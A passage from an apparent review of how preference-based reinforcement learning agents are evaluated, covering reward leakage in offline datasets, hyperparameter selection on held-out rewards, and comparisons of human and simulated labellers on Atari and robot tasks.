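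Most preference-based agents have no curiosity reward, so this result does not directly explain their scores. It matters more when researchers add an incentive to explore. Freire and colleagues gave an agent trained on preferences a bonus for behaviour that had rarely appeared in its comparisons. The agent's return rose on a task in which only one sequence of ten correct choices earns any reward. The bonus may simply have helped the agent find behaviour worth getting feedback on. But in a game where exploring earns points, a researcher who uses such a bonus should also train an agent on the bonus alone and subtract that agent's score.

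Shah, Wild and colleagues proposed testing agents in Minecraft instead, because people pursue many goals there and the game does not favour any one of them. Their tasks, such as building a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it, have no reward function to hold out, so people judge the results.

### Recordings of good behaviour

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour and never acts in the environment during training. *PrefMoE* and DPPO, described earlier, learn from preferences in this way. To test such a method, researchers typically take a standard dataset and delete its rewards. If they use a reward model, they train it on comparisons and fill in the missing rewards with its predictions. But the recordings often come from agents trained on the deleted reward, so an agent that merely copies them will score well.

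Shin and colleagues checked how much the rewards in such datasets matter. They trained agents on 17 datasets from D4RL, a widely used offline benchmark, first with the true rewards and then with every reward replaced by the dataset's average or by zero. Neither replacement contains any information about which behaviour is better. Some of the scores, averaged over three runs, were:

| Dataset | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero reward everywhere | Random policy |
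|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 |
| Traffic merging, random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 |
| Maze, medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

HalfCheetah is a two-legged running robot. A partly trained agent produced the "medium" recordings of the robots, while "medium" in the maze's name refers to its size.

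The algorithm behind these scores, advantage-weighted regression, copies the recorded actions and gives more weight to those with a higher advantage. If every reward is zero, every action has the same advantage and weight, so the algorithm reduces to behavioural cloning. Cloning is enough when the recordings are good. In the maze, the recordings show an agent travelling to randomly chosen places, so copying them does not take the agent to the place where the true reward is highest.

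These figures change how one should interpret a learned reward's score. Shin and colleagues also trained agents on reward models fitted to simulated preferences, and rescaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an agent trained on the true reward gets 100. With their best way of choosing comparisons, agents trained on the learned reward scored 93.6 on the medium Hopper data and 86.4 in the medium maze. On the same scale, an agent trained on the average reward scores about 104 on Hopper and −16 in the maze, so only the maze result is evidence that the agent learned something from the preferences.

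### Why even a reversed reward can work

Some agents trained on useless rewards do much better than the behaviour in the recordings, so copying does not fully explain their performance. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents using five algorithms. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. The table gives scores for the ATAC algorithm, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance.

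| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Behavioural cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

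On the medium Hopper data, an agent rewarded for the opposite of the task scored higher than one trained on the true reward.

Li and colleagues trace this to pessimism in the algorithm and a bias in the recordings, which have to act together. An offline agent cannot try an action to see what happens, so many algorithms pessimistically assume that anything absent from the recordings would turn out badly. Hopper's recordings are biased because they stop when the robot falls, so the long ones are mostly the good ones. A pessimistic agent avoids situations in which the recordings run out, so in Hopper it avoids falling.

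A small grid containing a key, worth +1, and lava, worth −1, illustrates the mechanism. Recordings in which the agent touched the lava ended early, while an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. A pessimistic algorithm treated the missing remainder of these short recordings as the worst possible outcome. It learned the same policy with all three wrong rewards, and that policy reached the key. Behavioural cloning failed because it copies single actions without accounting for where they eventually lead.

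They also proved a more general result. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximizes the reward it is given while staying within the situations and actions in the data. If every policy that stays within the data does well on the true reward, it hardly matters which reward the algorithm receives. Episode endings therefore leak information here too, even when the agent never sees an environment whose episodes can end.

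The effect weakens or disappears in several cases. HalfCheetah's recordings all last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate quality, and in most cases wrong rewards did about as well as cloning or worse. The medium-replay recordings of Hopper and Walker come from many different policies, so the agent can stay within the data in many ways, some of them poor. The true reward generally did better on these recordings. The effect also depends on the algorithm. CQL, another popular method, scored 81.4 on the medium Walker data with the true reward but only 2.0 with every reward set to zero.

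In a set of robot-arm tasks, Li and colleagues introduced the bias themselves by ending an episode when the arm succeeded. The arm then inserted a peg successfully 92% of the time when trained with the negated reward, 82% with the true reward and 58% with cloning. In the original version of these tasks, every recording lasts 500 steps, and they say such data generally lack this bias.

### Control runs with wrong rewards

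Li and colleagues recommend that anyone who evaluates an offline algorithm should also train it on wrong rewards. The difference between the scores separates what the algorithm learned from the reward from what it got from the data. They summarise the control runs in one number,

bias = J\* / max(J\* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_negated), 0),

where J\* is an estimate of the best possible score and the other three are the true scores of agents trained on the wrong rewards. If J\* is 100, the medium Hopper data have a bias of 100 / (100 − 91.5) = 11.8, and the medium-expert HalfCheetah data have a bias of 100 / (100 − 41.0) = 1.7. When even the worst control run reaches J\*, the bias is infinite.

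Shin and colleagues use a different formula to decide which datasets can test a reward-learning method. They compare the score from training with the true reward to three uninformed scores, which come from training with the average reward, training with zero reward, and following a random policy. They divide the drop from the true-reward score to the best uninformed score by the drop to the worst one. This gives (134.6 − 44.8) / (134.6 − 30.5) = 86% for the medium maze and zero for the medium Hopper data. They set the threshold at 20% and kept five of the 17 datasets. One of the five, a simulated kitchen task, is doubtful because the scores with the true reward and with zero reward are both printed as 0.3, though the stated drop is 25%.

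The best control run is a fairer comparison than the worst for a claim that human feedback taught the agent something. On the medium-replay Hopper data, agents trained on wrong rewards scored between 48.1 and 77.2. An agent that scored 70 with a learned reward would beat the worst control but lose to one trained on random numbers.

### Researchers who can see the score

A researcher training an agent must choose a learning rate, network sizes, how many labels to collect and when, and which checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy from some point in training) to report. If the researcher tries several options and keeps the one with the highest held-out return, the reward has influenced the agent even though the learning algorithm never uses it. A choice among 20 settings can carry up to log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of information about the reward, and one bit was enough in CartPole.

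Choosing in this way inflates the reported score even when the choice makes no difference. Suppose 20 settings are equally good and their measured scores differ only by chance, following a normal distribution. The probability that all 20 scores lie below x standard deviations from the true mean is Φ(x)²⁰, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single score does. The expected value of the highest score is therefore

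∫ x · 20 φ(x) Φ(x)¹⁹ dx ≈ 1.87,

where φ is the normal density. The best of the 20 settings looks about 1.87 standard deviations better than it is. For 5 settings the figure is 1.16, and for 100 it is 2.51. If the true mean is 1,000 points and the standard deviation between runs is 100, the winner of 20 will appear to score about 1,187. Averaging five runs per setting reduces the expected excess to about 84 points. Running the winner again with new random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events in a run, removes it.

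Li and colleagues tried up to four settings for each algorithm, dataset and reward, with two seeds each on the D4RL data, and picked the setting with the best true score. One agent, trained on random rewards, averaged 101.1 during this search but only 58.8 over ten new seeds. The researchers suggest that two seeds were too few. The ten new runs had a standard error of 9.4, which implies a standard deviation of about 30 between seeds, so an average over two seeds could easily be off by 20 points.

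Their published scores do not have this inflation because they used new seeds. But they used the true score to choose the wrong-reward agents' settings, which control how pessimistic the algorithm is. Their results therefore show how well an agent can do with a useless reward when the level of pessimism is well chosen. Somebody without access to the true reward might choose worse settings.

Fresh seeds cannot correct for that kind of help because, when settings differ in quality, the held-out reward identifies one that is really better and will still be better on the next run. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues measured how much researchers gain from choosing settings this way in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (2021). They trained more than 10,000 agents to imitate experts on nine robot tasks, using 100 random settings for each of three algorithms. They then simulated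 people who each try 25 of these settings and pick one, using either the environment reward or a measure that does not need it.

All three algorithms matched or beat the expert on almost every task when the reward was used to choose settings and checkpoints. Hussenot and colleagues argue that an algorithm designed to mimic an expert should not do significantly better than the expert, and that such results come from using the reward for selection. On four tasks with a simulated hand, all three algorithms scored much lower when settings and checkpoints were chosen without the reward. They object to the usual practice because, if the reward were available for choosing settings, one could train on it directly.

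The reward can be used for selection at several levels. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) evaluated each training run at ten points, kept the highest average reward, and searched for the settings that maximised it.

Christiano and colleagues were more restrained, reusing settings that already worked for ordinary reinforcement learning and adjusting only the entropy bonus, a term that keeps the robots' policies from becoming predictable too early. They set it to 0.001 for the swimmer and 0.01 for every other robot. Limiting the tuning reduces the leak but does not eliminate it, because earlier researchers had found the standard Atari settings by training agents on game scores. Christiano and colleagues also kept features such as the ensemble and the allowance for labelling errors because early experiments had shown that they helped, and their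 published tests of most of these features measure the true reward. The robots' labellers gave a quarter of their comparisons before training began, and the Atari labellers gave about a tenth. The paper does not explain the choice of these fractions.

### Choosing settings without the reward

Researchers can tune on other tasks, whose rewards they are free to look at, and then reuse the settings. Hussenot and colleagues found that this works well for some algorithms and badly for others. On a scale where the expert scores 1, tuning on Hopper instead of on the door-opening task itself lowered behavioural cloning's door-opening score from 1.05 to 1.01, but lowered the score of a GAIL-family algorithm from 1.04 to 0.08. Results improved when they tuned on several tasks at once, and settings carried over better between similar tasks.

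Another option is to use a substitute measure on the task itself. The best one Hussenot and colleagues found is the distance between the states the agent visits and those in the expert's demonstrations. Choosing settings by this distance gave scores close to the expert's on average, and did better than tuning on all the other tasks in the same suite. A researcher who works from preferences usually has no demonstrations, and the most obvious replacement, the total learned reward, was one of the worst measures in this study. The learned reward keeps changing during training, and its scale often depends on the settings, so totals from different runs are hard to compare. The predicted reward of a model trained on comparisons has the same two problems.

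Newer work confirms that plausible substitutes can mislead. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) ranked 12 checkpoints per training run on eight simulated manipulation tasks, without letting the robots act. Ranking by the mean squared difference between the policy's actions and those in unseen demonstrations never picked the best checkpoint, which a random choice would pick about one time in twelve. This ranking had a correlation of −0.22 with the ranking by actual success.

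The paper's own measure ignores deviations no larger than those between successful demonstrations in similar situations. After a large deviation, it gives less weight to the rest of the demonstration, because the real robot would probably no longer be in those situations. It picked the best checkpoint 44% of the time, with a correlation of 0.83. It needs a set of successful runs, so someone still has to recognise success but doesn't have to score each step.

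For preference-based training, the natural measure for choosing settings is the reward model's accuracy on comparisons it has not seen, which uses only the labeller's judgments. High accuracy does not guarantee good behaviour, as Bakshi and Bose's drawer case showed. The measure also cannot help choose settings that affect only the policy. For those, a researcher could show labellers clips from the competing agents and ask which are better, though this takes more human time.

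Researchers who tune on the held-out reward can at least report how much they tuned. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) reports the expected performance of the best of a fixed number of random settings, so that every method gets the same number of attempts. Orsini and colleagues report the score that only the top 5% of random settings exceed. The best of 13 random settings has about an even chance of exceeding that score (1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.49), so the score is roughly what 13 attempts would achieve.

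## What agents score on a reward they never saw

A held-out score is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose an agent scores 1,200 points in Seaquest, an Atari submarine game. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists standard reference scores for Seaquest of about 68 for an agent that moves at random and 42,055 for a professional human player. The agent has learned something, but we can't tell from its score whether the feedback, the learning algorithm or the game itself limited it.

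To find out, researchers train other agents in the same environment and change one ingredient at a time.

| Comparison run | What a gap between it and the human-feedback run reflects |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the environment reward | The overall effect of replacing the reward with a limited number of human judgments |
| The same method and number of labels, with a simulated labeller | Human mistakes, human priorities, and differences in when the labels arrive |
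| Imitation of demonstrations, with no feedback | What the feedback adds to the demonstrations |
| A different method given human feedback | How well each method uses the feedback |

A simulated labeller is a program that answers each comparison by picking the clip that earned more of the held-out reward, so its answers contain no mistakes and reflect no preferences other than the reward. If an agent trained on these answers still scores lower than one trained on the reward itself, the loss comes from reducing the reward to a few thousand comparisons.

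### Fifteen minutes of feedback on Bowling

Warnell and colleagues had nine people train Deep TAMER agents to play Atari Bowling. Each trainer first played two games to provide a human score for comparison, then practised giving feedback for 10 minutes. The experimenter then reset the agent, and the trainer trained it again in a recorded 15-minute session, which typically produced about 1,000 feedback signals.

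The agents' average score passed the trainers' average after 7 minutes and a professional games tester's after 15. Six of the nine trainers ended up with an agent that bowled better than they did. Two games are a small sample of a player's ability, so the comparisons between individual trainers and their agents are less reliable than the average over all nine.

Five people also trained agents with the original TAMER, which uses a linear model, on the same screen images. Those agents learned no useful policy, so human feedback was not enough without a model that could extract the relevant information from the images.

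The researchers also trained agents on the game's score with two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms. Double DQN learns the value of each action from stored experience, and A3C adjusts the policy directly while many copies of the agent play in parallel. Neither learned to bowl in 15 minutes, as expected of algorithms that usually need tens of millions of frames. But they also do badly at Bowling after 50 to 100 million steps, with several published agents scoring between 35 and 70 points out of a possible 270.

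Warnell and colleagues think the score arrives too rarely for these algorithms. A player gets points only after the ball reaches the pins, but a trainer can immediately approve of the bowler's position or the ball's spin. Bowling therefore favours human feedback, and the researchers chose it partly because agents trained on the score play it badly. They did not test a simulated trainer that gave equally frequent signals, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of human judgment from that of more frequent feedback.

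### Robots trained with 700 comparisons

For each of eight simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues trained one agent on 700 human comparisons, which take a person 35 to 58 minutes to answer at 3 to 5 seconds each. They trained other agents on 350, 700 or 1,400 simulated comparisons, and others on the environment reward.

With 700 labels, their method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the environment reward in all eight tasks, although training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated labels, it did slightly better than training on the environment reward. The simulated labels contain no information beyond that reward, but the researchers suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because the reward model gives credit to any behaviour that is usually followed by high reward. For example, if a robot tends to run well after straightening up, the model may reward straightening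 up, which gives the agent useful guidance sooner.

A similar advantage appears in some newer experiments but not in others. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms from recordings, using either the environment reward or a reward model fitted to a large number of simulated comparisons. Arms trained with the reward model succeeded more often at opening a door (90.4% against 79.2%) and sliding a plate (62.4% against 56.0%), but less often at opening a drawer (80.4% against 83.2%) and sweeping an object into a hole (59.0% against 65.6%).

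In the robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, so 700 human labels were as useful as 350 to 700 simulated ones. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where human labels did significantly better. The researchers had asked the labellers to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The environment reward also included a simple hand-written bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

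Each human-feedback result comes from a single training run, while the other curves are averages of five. Chance could therefore explain some of the differences between results with human and simulated labels, including part of the difference on Ant. The labelling also varied by task. One of the researchers labelled two of the tasks because time was short, and progress on the one-legged Hopper was irregular because a contractor did not keep to the labelling schedule.

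### Atari games with 5,500 comparisons

Atari games needed more labels. Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven games. Each comparison covered two clips of 25 steps, so the labellers saw at most 275,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or 0.55%. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels would take about 5 hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would save little money.

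The results with simulated labels varied by game. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained with just 3,300 labels matched or came close to agents trained on the environment's reward. In Seaquest and Qbert, they eventually came near that level but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they never reached it, though the Space Invaders agent often passed the first level and the Breakout agent scored about 20 points, or 50 with enough labels.

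Agents trained on human labels usually scored the same as or slightly below agents trained on the same number of simulated labels, and often about the same as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated labels. The researchers suggest three possible reasons: people make mistakes, contractors who shared a run did not always agree, and they worked at uneven rates, so many labels could come from a short stretch of training in which the agent's behaviour hardly varied.

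Agents trained on human feedback did worst in Qbert, where they failed to get past the first level. The researchers suspect that short clips of this game are confusing and hard to judge.

Training on human feedback did best in Enduro, a racing game. An agent that presses buttons at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so A3C rarely earns points to learn from. The simulated labeller was little help, because it rewards only what the score rewards. The human labellers tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, even when the agent did not pass a car. The agent trained on their answers beat the A3C agent trained on the score, and did about as well as published agents trained on the score with DQN, the predecessor of Double DQN.

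That last comparison separates the effect of the reward from that of the learning algorithm. A DQN agent can learn to play Enduro well from the game's score. The labellers made up for A3C's poor exploration, which is useful but isn't evidence that their judgment defined good driving better than the score did.

As with the robot tasks, each human-feedback curve for Atari shows a single run, while the curves it is compared with are averages of three runs. The wins in Enduro and losses in Qbert have plausible explanations, but nobody repeated the human-feedback runs to see how much the scores would change.

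### What demonstrations add

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested nine games with up to 6,800 labels each and replaced A3C with a method based on DQN. Most of their runs used a simulated labeller. Without demonstrations, the change of algorithm had a large effect on the scores:

| Game | DQN, 3,400 labels | DQN, 6,800 labels | A3C, 3,300 labels | A3C, 5,500 labels |
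|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 40 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,400 | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Qbert | 7,800 | 5,800 | 5,000 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 |

Neither algorithm is always better. A held-out score therefore depends on the learning algorithm as well as the feedback, and comparing two papers' scores can be misleading if they used different algorithms. In BeamRider and Qbert, DQN also scored lower with twice as many labels. Random variation between runs may explain this, which is another reason to be cautious about single runs.

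An expert games tester recorded between three and nine demonstration episodes of each game. At 15 steps per second, this took about 12 minutes for Private Eye and 84 minutes for Qbert. Labelling took much longer, about 9 hours for 6,800 labels at the researchers' assumed rate of 750 per hour.

The agent first learned to imitate the demonstrations. A labeller then compared clips of its behaviour, and training alternated between the reward model and the policy as more labels arrived. In some runs, a program also created up to 1,000 labels by pairing clips of the early agent with clips from the demonstrations and marking the demonstration as better.

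Ibarz and colleagues compared this method with imitation alone. Feedback improved on imitation in every game except Private Eye, and in six of the nine games 1,133 labels, the fewest tested, were enough for an improvement. In Private Eye, feedback without the automatic labels made the agent much worse than imitation alone.

Agents trained on preferences without demonstrations made no progress in Private Eye or in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must explore a series of dangerous rooms to find keys and treasure. Both games give points so rarely that random play almost never earns any. If neither clip in a pair contains any points, the simulated labeller must label the pair a tie, and the reward model cannot learn from a long series of ties which behaviour to reward. With demonstrations, the agent starts by visiting places where points are available, so its clips differ in ways that a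 labeller can judge.

In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, helped significantly, and half of them worked about as well as the full set. But in Enduro, demonstrations lowered the score because the tester drove worse than the trained agents. In Breakout, the best strategy is to break through one side of the wall and let the ball bounce around behind it. The tester never did this, so automatic labels that always favoured the tester's play reduced the agent's score.

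Ibarz and colleagues also list scores for the same kind of agent trained on demonstrations and the environment reward. The feedback column below comes from runs with 6,800 simulated labels plus the automatic ones.

| Game | Human demonstrator | Demonstrations and feedback | Demonstrations and environment reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
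| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Agents trained on feedback outscored agents trained on the environment reward in Pong and Private Eye and scored lower in the other seven games. The last column helps to explain the low scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent trained on feedback got only 9% of the demonstrator's score, but the agent trained on the environment reward got only 14%, so most of the gap to the demonstrator must come from the learning algorithm. In Seaquest, by contrast, the agent trained on the environment reward scored 25 times as high as the one trained on feedback.

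The poor Seaquest result is partly a side effect of hiding the end of each game from the agent, which the researchers did to prevent an information leak. The submarine must surface for air or the game ends, but the agent saw only a small penalty from the simulated labeller instead of the ending. It gained more by staying down and shooting than it lost through the penalty, so it never learned to surface. The comparisons also did a poor job of conveying that bringing a full group of divers to the surface is worth far more than shooting an enemy, because they don't record how much better one clip is than another.

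### Where human labels fell behind simulated ones

Ibarz and colleagues repeated the runs that used demonstrations, replacing the simulated labels with either 3,400 or 6,800 labels per game from human contractors. In most games the agents scored about as well as with simulated labels. They scored higher only in BeamRider, probably because the contractors rewarded promising behaviour before it earned points. They scored clearly lower in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

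When a simulated labeller provides the feedback, a low score means either that the reward model did not fit the labels or that the agent did not find behaviour the model rates highly. With human labels, the labellers may also have made mistakes or wanted something other than a high score. To separate these two causes, the researchers made the simulated labeller give wrong answers at a chosen rate. The human contractors had been wrong on 5% to 10% of comparisons. Errors at that rate made little difference in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, where so few comparisons are informative that each wrong answer matters more.

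Mistakes therefore explain part of the gap in Montezuma's Revenge but little of it in Breakout or Pong. The researchers' explanation for those two games is that the labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring.

The simulated labeller also answered sooner, after every round of training, while the contractors' answers arrived about every six hours, or 12 rounds. An agent can change considerably in that time, so some of the human disadvantage may come from slower answers rather than worse ones. Running the simulated labeller on the contractors' schedule would have tested this.

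### Human feedback in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers often use simulated labels for their main results and human labels for a smaller test. For example, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (September 2026) uses only simulated labels in its main experiments and adds a test on crowd-sourced labels. The paper suggests that a crowd's labels may combine several different sets of preferences, which makes them hard to fit with algorithms designed around a single labeller.

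*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also used simulated labels for most of its experiments, but tested its method on five Atari games with labels from real people. Fifteen evaluators with gaming experience each made 50 comparisons per game, or 750 per game. The agent learns offline, from recordings.

OPRIDE tries to ask only questions whose answers would change the policy. It fits several reward models to the labels collected so far, and from each it derives a value function V, which estimates the total future reward. It then looks for the pair of clips that maximises

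|(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|,

where A and B are the clips and V₁ and V₂ are two of the value functions. Suppose V₁ gives A a value of 10 and B a value of 3, while V₂ gives them 4 and 5. The expression equals |6 − (−2)| = 8, and the two functions disagree about which clip is better, so a human answer will count against one of them. If both functions overrated A and B by the same amount, the expression would be zero, and the answer would not help to choose between them.

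The method also lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7 for the 30% of the data where its value estimates disagree most. A reward ten steps away then counts for about 3% of its full value instead of 90%, so errors in distant predictions have less influence.

The table compares OPRIDE's scores with those of IDRL, the best of the four earlier preference methods that Yang and colleagues tested, and with the reference scores from *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*.

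| Game | Random play | IDRL | OPRIDE | Professional human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.7 | 15.3 | 17.8 | 14.6 |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 153.7 | 256.7 | 30.5 |
| Qbert | 163.9 | 8,294 | 13,535 | 13,455 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 2,941 | 3,478 | 42,055 |
| Asterix | 210.0 | 357 | 427 | 8,503 |

OPRIDE had the highest score in all five games. It matched or beat the professional in three of them, but it closed only 8% of the gap between random play and the professional's score in Seaquest, and less than 3% in Asterix. The other three methods scored worse than random play in Asterix.

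Much of the apparent improvement over 2017, when human feedback could not get an agent past the first level of Qbert, may come from the recordings OPRIDE learned from. The earlier agents had to discover good play for themselves, and the control runs with wrong rewards showed that recordings can account for much of an offline agent's score. Yang and colleagues ran such controls for simulated robot-arm tasks, where OPRIDE used ten labels per task. The feedback clearly helped in a sweeping task, where OPRIDE scored 78.5 and an agent whose rewards were all zero scored 29.0. It added almost nothing in a pushing task, where the scores were 59.1 and 57.5.

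The Atari experiments compared OPRIDE only with other preference methods. The results are good evidence that OPRIDE makes better use of human feedback than those methods do. But the experiments included no imitation run, no run on the environment reward and no simulated labeller, so we can't tell how much of the score came from the feedback, or what was lost by using people instead of the reward.

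Luu and colleagues reduced the number of human labels further. Their method uses a network trained on videos of everyday human activity to measure how similar two clips look. It matches unlabelled clips to labelled ones and copies the preference across, turning a few human answers into thousands of labels. On the medium-replay recordings of Hopper, they started with ten comparisons labelled by people. An agent trained on those ten scored 36.5, while one trained on the expanded set scored 91.1, slightly above the 87.5 of an agent trained on the environment reward. They used human labels here because simulated labels had failed with every method they tried, even in large numbers.

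They also tested a real robot arm. It had no environment reward to hold out, so they counted successes instead. For each of two tasks, they recorded 50 demonstrations, half of them failures.

| Task | Human labels | Imitation | Labels alone | Expanded labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a banana | 5 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Open a drawer | 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The comparison with imitation shows that human judgments can help when the recordings include both successes and failures, because imitation copies the failures too, while the labels help the robot tell them apart. With ten attempts per method, however, only the largest difference is convincing. If two methods were equally good at lifting the banana and had 13 successes between them, a split of 8 to 5 or wider in favour of a given method would still occur about one time in six. The same calculation gives about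 1% for the 8 to 2 split between expanded labels and imitation.

The information shown to labellers can also affect what a human study measures. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) showed its five volunteers the environment return of each segment above the animation, as a guide for pairs they found hard to judge. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the segment with the lower return. But whenever a volunteer used the return to settle a difficult pair, the answer came from the held-out reward, as it would with a simulated labeller, so the scores cannot show how well the agents would have done with feedback based on the volunteers' judgment alone.

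The largest of these human studies, *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025), used feedback from 50 trainers. An earlier project had collected it on Bowling and two games in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings, Find Treasure and Hide and Seek. Each trainer had rated an agent continuously for 5 minutes in Bowling and 10 minutes in each of the other two. Ji and Chen found that people's standards shifted over a session, so nearly identical behaviour could get very different ratings at different times. They therefore compared ratings only within windows of about 5 seconds. Each window held ten ratings, which gave 45 pairs, and they treated a pair as a tie if its ratings differed by less than 5% of the scale.

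They fitted a reward model to each person's feedback, and in one version let all 50 models vote on which of two clips was better. Agents then continued training for 15 to 50 minutes without a human. In Find Treasure and Hide and Seek, the agents trained on the votes did better than agents trained on a detailed reward written by experts. However, the agents also received a sparse reward from the environment during the human sessions, so the result doesn't show how well agents do with human feedback alone.

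The study is still useful for judging the earlier single runs, because it shows how much the results depend on the trainer. With feedback from the 15 people who had done best on a set of cognitive tests, agents trained on one person's comparisons clearly beat agents trained by the older method, which predicts ratings directly. With all 50 people included, the agents trained on comparisons did slightly worse than the others in Find Treasure. A study with only one trainer could have favoured either method, depending on the trainer.

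## Simulated labellers that answer from the held-out reward

Most research on learning from preferences relies mainly on simulated labels, as Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues noted in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024). A simulated labeller, also called a scripted teacher, synthetic labeller or oracle, is a program that picks whichever clip earned more of the environment's reward. The learning algorithm receives its answers in the same form as a person's, and researchers later use the same reward to measure the trained agent.

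### What remains hidden

Every label from a simulated labeller depends on the held-out reward. A label that picks the better of two clips carries at most one bit of information about the reward, so 1,000 labels can carry up to 1,000 bits. This does not count as a leak, because the information arrives through the labeller's feedback, but the reward is this labeller's only source of information. In such an experiment, "human feedback" describes only the format of the data, and the reward is held out only in the sense that the learner never receives its values.

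Some simulated labels contain information beyond the reward. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* has one setting where the labeller compares two actions in the same state using the optimal advantage, which measures how good an action is if the agent acts perfectly from then on. Calculating it requires knowing the best policy, so each label gives the agent some information about that policy.

A simulated labeller makes the results easier to interpret. Its preferences match the reward exactly, so a low return can only mean the learning method failed. The experiment therefore tests whether a method can recover a known reward from a limited number of comparisons.

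Experiments with simulated labellers cannot test whether people can supply the same comparisons. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, by Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, lists fatigue, distraction, delays and disagreement between labellers among the things simulated feedback can miss. People may also misunderstand the task. The program reads the reward from the simulator, while a person has to judge from a video in which the important object may be barely visible.

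People also have expectations about the agent when they judge a clip, unlike a program that adds up the reward within it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected their preferences, and simple interventions could change those beliefs. For example, someone who expects a robot to recover from a stumble may rate the stumble differently from someone who expects it to fall.

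### Why researchers use a program anyway

Researchers simulate labellers mainly because people take many hours to give enough answers. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a set of benchmark tasks for preference learning, compared six ways of choosing which clips to ask about. On one simulated robot, they ran each method ten times with 2,000 questions per run, which takes 120,000 answers. The contractors of Christiano and colleagues needed 3 to 5 seconds per answer, and at that rate people would have needed 100 to 167 hours to answer every question. Metcalf and colleagues did use people, and collected about 280,000 judgments from 2,033 participants to test one learning method on three tasks.

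A simulated labeller is also repeatable, so researchers can test two algorithms against exactly the same one and run each algorithm with many random seeds. Most of the human-feedback results from 2017 come from single runs, so it is hard to tell a better method from a lucky one. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore want simulated feedback to remain a core part of evaluation, alongside tests with people.

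### Labellers that make mistakes

A labeller who always picks the clip with the higher reward is unrealistic, so Lee and colleagues built a simulated labeller with five adjustable parameters. They started from a perfect labeller, which they called Oracle, and changed one parameter at a time. To see what each change does, consider two clips of four steps each:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total reward |
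|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Clip B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

Oracle always picks clip A.

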